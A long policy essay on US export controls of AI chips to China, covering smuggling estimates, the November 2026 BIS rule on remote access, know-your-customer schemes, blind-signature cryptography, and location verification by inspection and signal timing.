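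An inventory of chips would also be useful for more ambitious plans. Any treaty limiting training would need one, and inspectors could not enforce the cap of about eight chips that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest without being able to find the rest. Some advocates therefore worry about smuggling because future inspectors would not know about the smuggled chips, a concern that has little to do with China's army. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* appeared when smuggling was still limited and proposed six countermeasures in case it grew.

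### Doubts among safety researchers

Others in the field think the controls make the danger worse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could start one. A government that believes its rival is trying to shut it out of a decisive technology has more reason to hurry and less reason to share what it learns about accidents.

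In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman present a simple mathematical model of a race in which each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest capability after subtracting its level of safety wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. A team with a big lead can be careful and still win, but the more a team fears a rival's victory, the more safety it will give up to prevent it. Chip controls could widen the American lead and also increase the fear on both sides. Supporters emphasise the lead and doubters emphasise the fear, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

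Another difficulty with Amodei's buffer is that American companies race mainly against each other, which export controls don't change. If OpenAI slowed down because China was two years behind, Google could overtake it. The companies would use the buffer for safety only if they agreed to slow down together or the government made them.

The evidence that chip controls endanger cooperation with China is mixed. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 and 2023 chip rules were already in place, so controls do not prevent every agreement. But when the United States loosened its controls, it asked for very little related to safety. The conditions on H200 sales cover supply, customers and performance tests, but do not require buyers to check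 their own models for dangerous abilities.

The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which undermines the plan for an inventory. American officials can ask Nvidia how many chips it has sold, but they have no such access to Huawei's records. A future treaty would need China's consent to obtain that access.

### Counting smuggled chips

In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen said that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, and each network offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers who heard that an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

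Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from indirect evidence. For a working paper published by CNAS (2025), Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. These figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024, though Grunewald and Fist thought the data patchy and probably unreliable. They combined the data with press reports in a probabilistic model and estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

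Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first covers chips diverted from the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that computing power equal to almost 300,000 H100s was diverted. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. The second covers chips reaching the Chinese black market. It multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000, then adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer.

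The estimate depends most on a guess about what share of smuggling investigators find. If known cases involve 100,000 chips that reached China and investigators find 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is 125,000 chips. If they find 10 per cent, it is a million. Epoch AI puts the share between 10 and 80 per cent, with a middle value of 25 per cent, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

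The estimates below convert different chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses this unit. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software. Each range is meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

| Estimate | Period | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
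| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them draw on the third. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from the CNAS paper. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the total in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and the other is a federal indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a front company.

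In that indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025, though Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of all the chips went there. The charges remain unproven. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made the case public, so investigators may know of other schemes that are not public. Most of the remaining cases are far smaller. One plea deal covered 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, and another case involved 400 older chips.

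### Three ways to judge the controls

People who call the controls a success or a failure often use different tests. The strictest is that no chips should leak, and the controls have clearly failed it, since even the low end of Epoch AI's range for leaked chips is nearly 300,000 H100s. But, as Freeh argued in answer to the cypherpunks, a control can be worth having even if some people evade it.

A second test is whether Chinese developers pay more, and they do. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at up to twice what the manufacturer charges. One broker's consignment, worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, sold for $103 million, although another's rose only from $180 million to $230 million. A wealthy company or a government may still regard double the price as affordable. Developers who choose Chinese chips face other difficulties. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead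 of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western hardware, when they can get it, for at least the next few years.

The third test, whether China has less computing power than it would otherwise have, matters most to the arguments for delay. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about 3 per cent of the world's. China therefore had a little under a tenth of the world total, or the equivalent of nearly 1.9 million H100s.

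The low share could have other causes, but the licence applications give some idea of how much demand the controls held back. In six months, companies applied to export 3.4 million chips to China that were at least as fast as an H100, almost twice what China had in total. Some companies probably asked for more than they would have bought, but the applications would have to overstate demand enormously for the controls to have made no difference.

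The same figures show how much China's supply of computing power depends on US licensing policy. In half a year, US officials approved exports of more computing power than Epoch AI's middle estimate of the amount smuggled in two years. If all of it had arrived, China's stock would have grown by nearly half. Beijing kept most of it out, so US controls were not the only cause of China's shortage in 2026.

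China's own production could change the total too. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis traced much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 to a stockpile of processor parts TSMC had made. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out, but calculated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make millions of the parts a month with less than half its advanced capacity. The main limit on Huawei's production would then be its supply of fast memory chips, which the United States also restricts.

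Chinese developers have less computing power, but their models are not very far behind. OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A follower can learn from published methods and train on a leader's outputs, so it needs less computing power to catch up than the leader needed to get there. It still needs chips to serve customers or run large numbers of AI agents, and a shortage limits both even when its models are nearly as good. Still, a seven-month lead is well short of the few years Amodei hoped to gain.

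## Identifying who rents computing power

An export licence controls who may receive a chip, but a company in Shanghai can rent the use of a chip in Malaysia without receiving it. To control rentals, a government has to make data-centre operators identify their customers. A rule that requires a business to do this, and sometimes to report the customer's identity, before providing a service is called a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. Banks have followed KYC rules for decades. The cypherpunks instead wanted a bank that could handle people's money without seeing where they spent it, and the cryptographer David Chaum had already worked out how to build one.

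### Coins the bank cannot recognise

An electronic payment normally leaves a trail because the bank moves money from one named account to another. Chaum (1983), in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, proposed digital coins instead. A coin consists of a serial number that the customer makes up and the bank's signature on it. The signature is a second number that only the bank can compute but anyone can check. If the bank saw the serial number when it signed, it could record who withdrew the coin and recognise it when a shop deposited it.

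Chaum found a way for the bank to sign something without seeing what it signs. Nick Szabo's *blind signatures* (Unenumerated, 2007) compares this to sealing a sheet of paper in an envelope with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.

The method uses RSA, a public-key scheme from 1977. The bank publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To sign a number, it raises the number to the power d, divides by n and keeps the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, dividing by n and keeping the remainder, which should be the original number. In practice, n has hundreds of digits, but the steps in *digital cash*, a set of EECS 70 course notes, also work with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. Let the serial number be 5.

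1. The customer picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and cubes it to get 8. Multiplying the coin by 8 gives 40, which leaves 7 on division by 33. The customer sends 7 to the bank.
2. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and signs the 7. The seventh power of 7 is 823,543, which leaves 28.
3. The customer divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14, the bank's signature on 5.
4. A shop cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, so the coin is good.

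The division in step 3 works because the customer cubed the blinding factor beforehand, and signing undoes the cubing. The bank has seen 7 and 28, while the shop deposits 5 and 14. The bank can't connect the two pairs, because a coin of 10 blinded with 16 would also have reached it as 7. With a realistic n, practically every coin fits what the bank saw, so even unlimited computing power would not help it. To stop customers from spending copies, the bank keeps a list of used serial numbers, which the shop checks before handing over the goods.

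Chaum wanted a payment system to address criminal use as well as privacy, and his design hides only the buyer's identity. The seller has to deposit the coin at the bank, so a blackmail victim who kept the blinding factor could help the bank find the blackmailer. May's anonymous markets would have needed to hide the identities of both buyer and seller.

This was the electronic cash that Hal Finney recommended to the Extropians in 1993. Chaum's company, DigiCash, tried to sell it. Mark Twain Bank in St Louis offered the coins to its customers from 1995, but few people wanted them, and DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in November 1998.

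### The bank proposal of 1998

A month later, four US banking regulators proposed a rule called "Know Your Customer". Each bank would have had to establish who its customers were, where their money came from and what transactions were normal for them, then monitor their accounts and report suspicious departures from what was normal. Banks already reported suspicious transactions and large cash deposits, but the rule would also have required them to profile every customer, including people not suspected of anything.

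The Libertarian Party and other groups organised an online protest. One of the four regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all of them hostile. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999, six months before the Clinton administration gave way on encryption export controls.

The opponents of bank profiling won only a temporary victory. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, and from 2003 banks had to verify the identity of anyone opening an account. From 2018, a Treasury rule also required banks to understand the purpose of each customer relationship, develop a risk profile and monitor the account, which is close to what the regulators had abandoned in 1999.

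### Proposals for cloud customers

BIS did not regard renting computing power as exporting, so nobody had to identify the renters for export-control purposes. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau reached this view in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014. The customer gets the results of a calculation while the machine stays where it is. After October 2022, a Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy.

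In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies keep records on customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading model, and report high-risk ones to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold as the technology changed, to avoid affecting other developers. Egan and Heim thought this had advantages over controlling chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip. They also hoped the reports would warn the government of sudden advances in AI by developers from any country.

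The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 was much broader. It originated in a January 2021 order by President Trump about foreign hackers who rented American servers, and President Biden's 2023 order added AI training. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and report those who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. They would have had to ask all their customers to find out which were foreign. The draft covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company that rented out its own Nvidia chips. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order.

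The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted rentals by placing conditions on chip buyers. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some buyers would have had to promise not to transfer chips, or rent out access to them, outside a list of partner countries. About a year after dropping that rule, BIS issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements on sales to Chinese companies' offices outside China. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

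Some members of Congress wanted to settle the legal question through legislation. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of an item as it controls the item's export. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In November BIS acted under existing law instead. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

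### The rule of November 2026

The new rule controls transfers of the chip and doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to supply a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is. Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the licence requirement simply by not asking.

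An operator in Malaysia who wants to rent out 500 H100s would have to work through several matters.

1. **Ownership.** The operator must find out who owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly. If the trail ends at a parent in Hangzhou, the rule may apply even though the customer is a Jakarta company.
2. **Amount.** The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, so 500 fall below it.
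3. **Linked data centres.** Sites count together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. If the customer already has 300 H100s at a linked site, the total is 800 and the operator needs a licence.
4. **Purpose.** Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt.
5. **Decision.** BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal.

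The limit could apply to each renter or to all such renters together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and advises its clients to comment on how the total is calculated. If small customers count together, an operator has to know who owns each one to calculate the total.

The rule also applies to chips after the first sale. If, two years after the sale, an operator starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, that change of use requires a licence, even if the operator took no part in the original export. The requirement still applies if the chip is built into a foreign-made server, although some other American parts are exempt from US controls when they make up only a small share of a foreign product.

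Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Chips already on their way to a buyer may qualify for a 30-day grace period.

A renter just below the limit, with 758 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed, could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in between five and six months, but would need nearly three years to train GPT-4. The limit therefore hinders companies at the frontier, and companies that need many chips to serve customers, more than it hinders someone who only wants to repeat what DeepSeek did in 2024.

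According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

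### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose case makes up much of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, is the best-known example of what the rule is meant to prevent. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that the company's internal records show $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls, including transactions with an Alibaba subsidiary. Even at an assumed $50,000 per installed chip, that would buy 266,000 chips, about 350 times the new limit.

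US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China, which was illegal without a licence long before November. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* that the New York Times reported something different, that Megaspeed had been running Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Alibaba called this "groundless". If the newspaper is right and the chips were outside China, the arrangement was at least arguably legal under the advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, but the new rule removes the doubt for future ones.

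Officials were already working on the rule, though concerns about Megaspeed may have hurried them. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that they were expected to show a draft to industry as soon as September.

### Whom each rule reaches

| Rule | Who comes under scrutiny | Smallest customer covered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
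| Bank proposal, 1998 | All bank customers | Anyone with an account | Regulators withdrew it in 1999; much of it returned after 2001 |
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Renters able to train a leading model | A threshold that officials would adjust | A proposal only |
| Commerce draft, 2024 | All foreign customers of American cloud companies | Any customer | The department had not finished it by January 2025 |
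| BIS rule, 2026 | Large renters, to establish whether they have a parent in a listed country | About 760 H100s | In force since 19 November |

About nine in ten American families had a bank account in 1998, and few could manage without one. By contrast, private citizens don't rent 758 H100s, which costs about $13 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Companies that do already sign contracts, pass credit checks and receive invoices, so Hughes's example of a magazine buyer whose name the shop doesn't need hardly applies to them.

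The privacy objection is stronger against the Commerce draft than against the BIS rule, because the draft would have asked a foreign student with a trial account for much the same details as a company training a leading model. The objection to the BIS rule could become stronger if operators add up all their small Chinese customers or check everyone as a precaution. To rely on the exemption for recommender systems, an operator also has to know what a customer is doing as well as who it is, since the same chips can run a shopping site or train a chatbot. The customer might reasonably regard what it is doing as a trade secret.

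Gilmore's argument about later governments also still applies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Americans have no Fourth Amendment right to keep bank records from the government, because they have already given the information to the bank. A cloud company's records of who owns its customers would probably get no better protection. An official who wanted to favour one company or punish another could use a list of who is training large models. But the list would be of businesses, and a government could do much less harm with it than with everyone's bank profile.

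### Whether the threshold will creep

Bank reporting is the best evidence that a narrow rule can widen without anyone deciding to widen it. In 1972 the Treasury told banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, worth more than $75,000 today. It did not change the threshold for half a century while prices rose, and by 2023 banks were filing about 20 million of these reports a year.

A fixed limit in TPP will behave the same way, because chips improve. Nvidia's 72-chip racks of 2024 score about 2.9 million TPP each, so a little over four of them reach the limit. If the score of a leading chip doubled every two years, 24 chips would reach it ten years after the H100. The limit would then cover university departments and medium-sized companies, though still not laptops. Officials could raise it, as they did for ordinary computers in the 1990s. But developers also keep learning to train good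 models with less computing, so a higher limit would let through more capable models than the present one does.

Officials can also lower a limit on purpose. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, buyers in most countries could have placed orders of up to 26.9 million TPP without an ordinary licence, an amount the White House equated with about 1,700 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The November limit is less than half that. The earlier limit applied to purchases and the November one to rentals to particular customers, so the lower number is not itself an example of creep. But BIS set both without a vote in Congress and could set the next one the same way. Egan and Heim's adjustable threshold would need some check on the officials adjusting it, such as requiring them to publish reasons and wait for comments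 before lowering it.

### Shell companies

A shell company exists on paper to hold money or sign contracts for someone else. A Chinese developer could set one up in Singapore and rent computing power through it, and the operator would have to find out who was behind it. Megaspeed's structure suggests how much work that could take. It owned seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to its 2024 accounts, and Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced its financing from Alibaba through units in two countries. A company that depends on a Chinese firm's loans and orders may have no Chinese parent, so an operator who looked only for a parent would miss it. The duty to look for indirect control is broader but harder to carry out.

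For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how well businesses carry out such checks. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up confidential companies, they sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms that sell this service in 182 countries. International standards required the firms to obtain proper proof of identity. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for it, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity document. Firms in rich countries, including the United States, did worse than those in tax havens.

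Data-centre operators may do better, because they have fewer large customers and could lose their supply of chips. They will get little help from the American register of company owners that Congress ordered in 2021, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

A developer can also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Each operator would see only its own share, and the linked-data-centre test would not apply. Training one model across such sites is slow, but serving customers from them is easy, since each site can handle requests on its own.

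### Proving eligibility without giving a name

Chaum thought businesses could protect themselves against dishonest customers without identifying everyone. *SECURITY WITHOUT IDENTIFICATION* (Chaum, 1985) proposed that people use a different pseudonym with each organisation and carry credentials from one organisation to another. An anonymous credential is a signed statement about its holder, such as "over 18", which the holder can present without giving a name. The signer checks the facts once and cannot later tell where the holder used the credential.

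An auditor could examine the ownership of a company that wants to rent computing power and sign a credential confirming that it has no parent in a listed country. The data centre would check the signature and learn nothing else about the company. The cryptography for this exists, so a rule that requires only proof of eligibility does not have to create a list of customers' names at every cloud company.

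Blind coins could limit how much computing a company rents in total, which operators could not do by checking identities unless they pooled their customer lists. If an issuer gave every company a monthly allowance of coins, each good for a fixed amount of computing, a company that spread its work over ten operators would run out as fast as one that used a single operator. Nobody would learn what a company had rented within its allowance, but a company that wanted more would have to identify itself.

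But an eligible company could sell its allowance of coins to an ineligible one, and someone with ten shell companies could collect ten allowances. Identity checks are open to the same frauds, though they leave investigators a name to pursue. In *Revokable and Versatile Electronic Money*, Jakobsson and Yung address a similar problem in digital cash by adding an ombudsman who can help to trace illegally issued coins while other users stay anonymous. Cypherpunks would recognise this arrangement from Clipper, which also relied on trusted officials to unlock private information only when they should. An ombudsman for computing power could expose a company's rental but not read anyone's messages, so a lapse would do less harm than under Clipper.

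Few companies will rent hundreds of chips without giving the operator their name, if only because someone has to be liable for the bill. Hiding customers' identities from the government would be more useful than hiding them from the operator. The operator might use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove to BIS that every large customer holds a valid credential. BIS would then have to trust the auditors who issued the credentials, and a bad auditor could let in the same shell companies that a careless operator would.

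## Checking where a chip is

An export licence specifies a chip's destination, but officials still have to check whether the chip stays there. One way is to have the chip send identifying information to someone outside the building where it is kept. Intel tried something similar with home computers in 1999 and provoked a boycott.

### The Pentium III serial number

On 20 January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III, its new processor for home and office computers, would carry a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. Companies could use the number to track their machines, and online shops could use it to check that a returning customer was using the same computer. Five days later two privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, called for a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside".

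They feared that companies would use the serial number to link their records about the same person and piece together much of what that person read and bought. A website can recognise a visitor by a cookie, a small file it leaves on the visitor's computer, but each site leaves its own cookie and the visitor can delete it. The serial number would be the same for every site that read it, and the owner could change it only by replacing the processor.

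Intel quickly promised to ship the processors with the number switched off. In February the German magazine *c't* reported that software could switch it on again. Intel said in April 2000 that its next generation of processors would not have the feature.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected that the processor serial number would not work as a security measure. A website has to ask a program on the visitor's computer for the number, and a dishonest visitor can make the program report any number. Advanced AI chips address this problem through attestation, in which the chip signs messages with a secret key it holds, much as Chaum's bank signed coins. A smuggler who copies a serial number from a label still cannot produce the right signature without the key.

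### Inspections, declarations and registries

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that "right now, there's no reliable way" for BIS to know where chips end up after the first export. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and any of these companies can divert them. The cheapest check is to have the owner declare where the chips are. Prosecutors can bring charges over a false declaration, but the declaration doesn't help them discover that it is false.

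*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, IAPS, 2026) examines checks that could be running within about a year. Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare serial numbers with the export records, but they can be deceived. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replica servers with copied labels in place of equipment already sent to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs. Inspectors also need to know what should be there, but BIS's records mostly show what companies have shipped to a buyer over time, not what the buyer still has.

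Inspecting by video saves inspectors a trip, but an operator could show them a fake video that AI generates in real time. Inspectors therefore have to make requests the operator couldn't have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

A registry would list every chip's serial number and owner. BIS could then pick chips at random and tell the owners to send them to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If an operator has secretly sold a tenth of its chips and BIS asks for 20, the chance that the operator still has all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the operator will probably get caught. Random returns are worse at finding small diversions. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the same request catches the operator about 18 per cent of the time.

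Data-centre staff already remove chips that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year, and they suggest that BIS keep spares to lend while an owner's chip is away. Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler who could get a chip through customs quickly might still meet it.

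### Timing a reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Onni Aarne and Asher Brass for IAPS, examines another method, which uses the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return.

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took.

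The number is different each time, so nobody can record an old reply and play it back. Since the signal has to travel in both directions, the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance = signal speed × total time ÷ 2

Light in ordinary optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. An inspector who allows for these faster links can say only that the chip is within 1,500 km, but a smuggler can't get around that limit because no signal travels faster than light.

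The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables do not run straight, and network equipment and signing add delays. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit at fibre speed.

Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from China. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip near Hanoi would have to answer a landmark there in less than a millisecond to show that it is not in China. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further, since the chip must lie inside all their circles.

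A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip whose traffic takes an indirect route. Suppose a chip in Jakarta takes 30 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore for this reason. At the speed of light, the chip could be up to 4,500 km from Singapore, a range that includes most of China. The reply time therefore can't rule out that the chip is in China, and someone has to investigate.

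Inspectors could draw smaller circles by assuming that signals travel at the usual speed of Internet traffic. At 100 km per millisecond, for example, a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 500 km. But a smuggler with a direct fibre line could keep the chip 1,000 km away and still pass. Avellar and Grunewald list fast private connections among the ways to cheat, along with taking control of a landmark server. They recommend building many landmarks near countries where diversion is likely, which allows a short distance limit without assuming that signals travel at usual Internet speeds.

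The method also can't locate a chip until someone plugs it in and connects it to a network. A smuggler can divert a chip from a warehouse and keep it from ever responding. An unexplained failure to respond is still a useful clue, but only if officials have a registry and know that the chip should be responding. Officials need other methods to track chips in transit. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

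### Cost, accuracy and staff

CSET compared these methods in *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* CSET thinks a good check has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailed-in chips, inventory software and other location methods, such as satellite positioning, were not secure enough, and some had other faults.

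Avellar and Grunewald are more hopeful about having chips mailed in for inspection. They rate checks of randomly chosen chips as highly effective, and more effective than video checks, provided embassy staff can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. They would start in a few places where diversion is likely, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, because each embassy would need secure storage and trained staff.

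To compare costs, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than timing in any scenario, so the ranking depends unusually little on guesses about prices and smuggling rates, at least within the ranges they tried. Feldgoise nevertheless said that timing has serious limitations, and wanted inspections as a follow-up.

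Locating chips by timing is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year, for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Engineers have already built a working prototype of the software for the H100.

CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, but usually enough for an export rule based on countries. The harder problem is that a chip's location doesn't identify its user, so officials need the customer checks as well. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of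 a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company, or might belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

Staff may be the scarcest resource. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would be too little for the bureau's work. They would have exporters, or private auditors accredited by BIS, do most of the checking, using timing as the routine test and visiting only where something looks wrong. No accreditation scheme exists yet. Auditors paid by exporters would also have a reason to overlook problems, so BIS would have to check some of their work.

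Feldgoise says it would be impossible to stop smuggling altogether, and that the aim is to detect and break up large rings. Avellar and Grunewald draw a warning from nuclear inspections. In the late 1980s, international inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. A registry of American chips could mislead officials in the same way if they overlooked chips that were never on it.

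### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill covered high-performance chips in two export classes and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The original version also required "mechanisms that implement location verification" on these chips.

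The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 is looser. It requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and the Commerce Department decides which mechanisms count. Options include signal timing and periodic audits at the data centre. The Act could therefore come into force without any chip reporting its location.

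*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in the two versions. The last column assumes that the Act becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
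| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce imposes them if it finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman wants an international pause in AI development and finds the bill too weak. The bill gives Commerce up to a year to require even basic checks and up to four years to require better ones, and Rehman expects AI to become dangerous sooner than that. Rehman also worries about the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. The bill also allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but Rehman objects that it doesn't require one, since the record could later help to verify a treaty. The changes in the text are clear, but Rehman has no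 legal training and only assumes that industry lobbying produced the longer deadlines.

Other safety advocates support the bill as a way to sell more chips. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which help smugglers. If BIS could check where chips are, the fund says, it could approve more exports. This argument should appeal to Nvidia's shareholders and to officials who want the world to use American technology, but less to people who, like Rehman, want AI development to pause.

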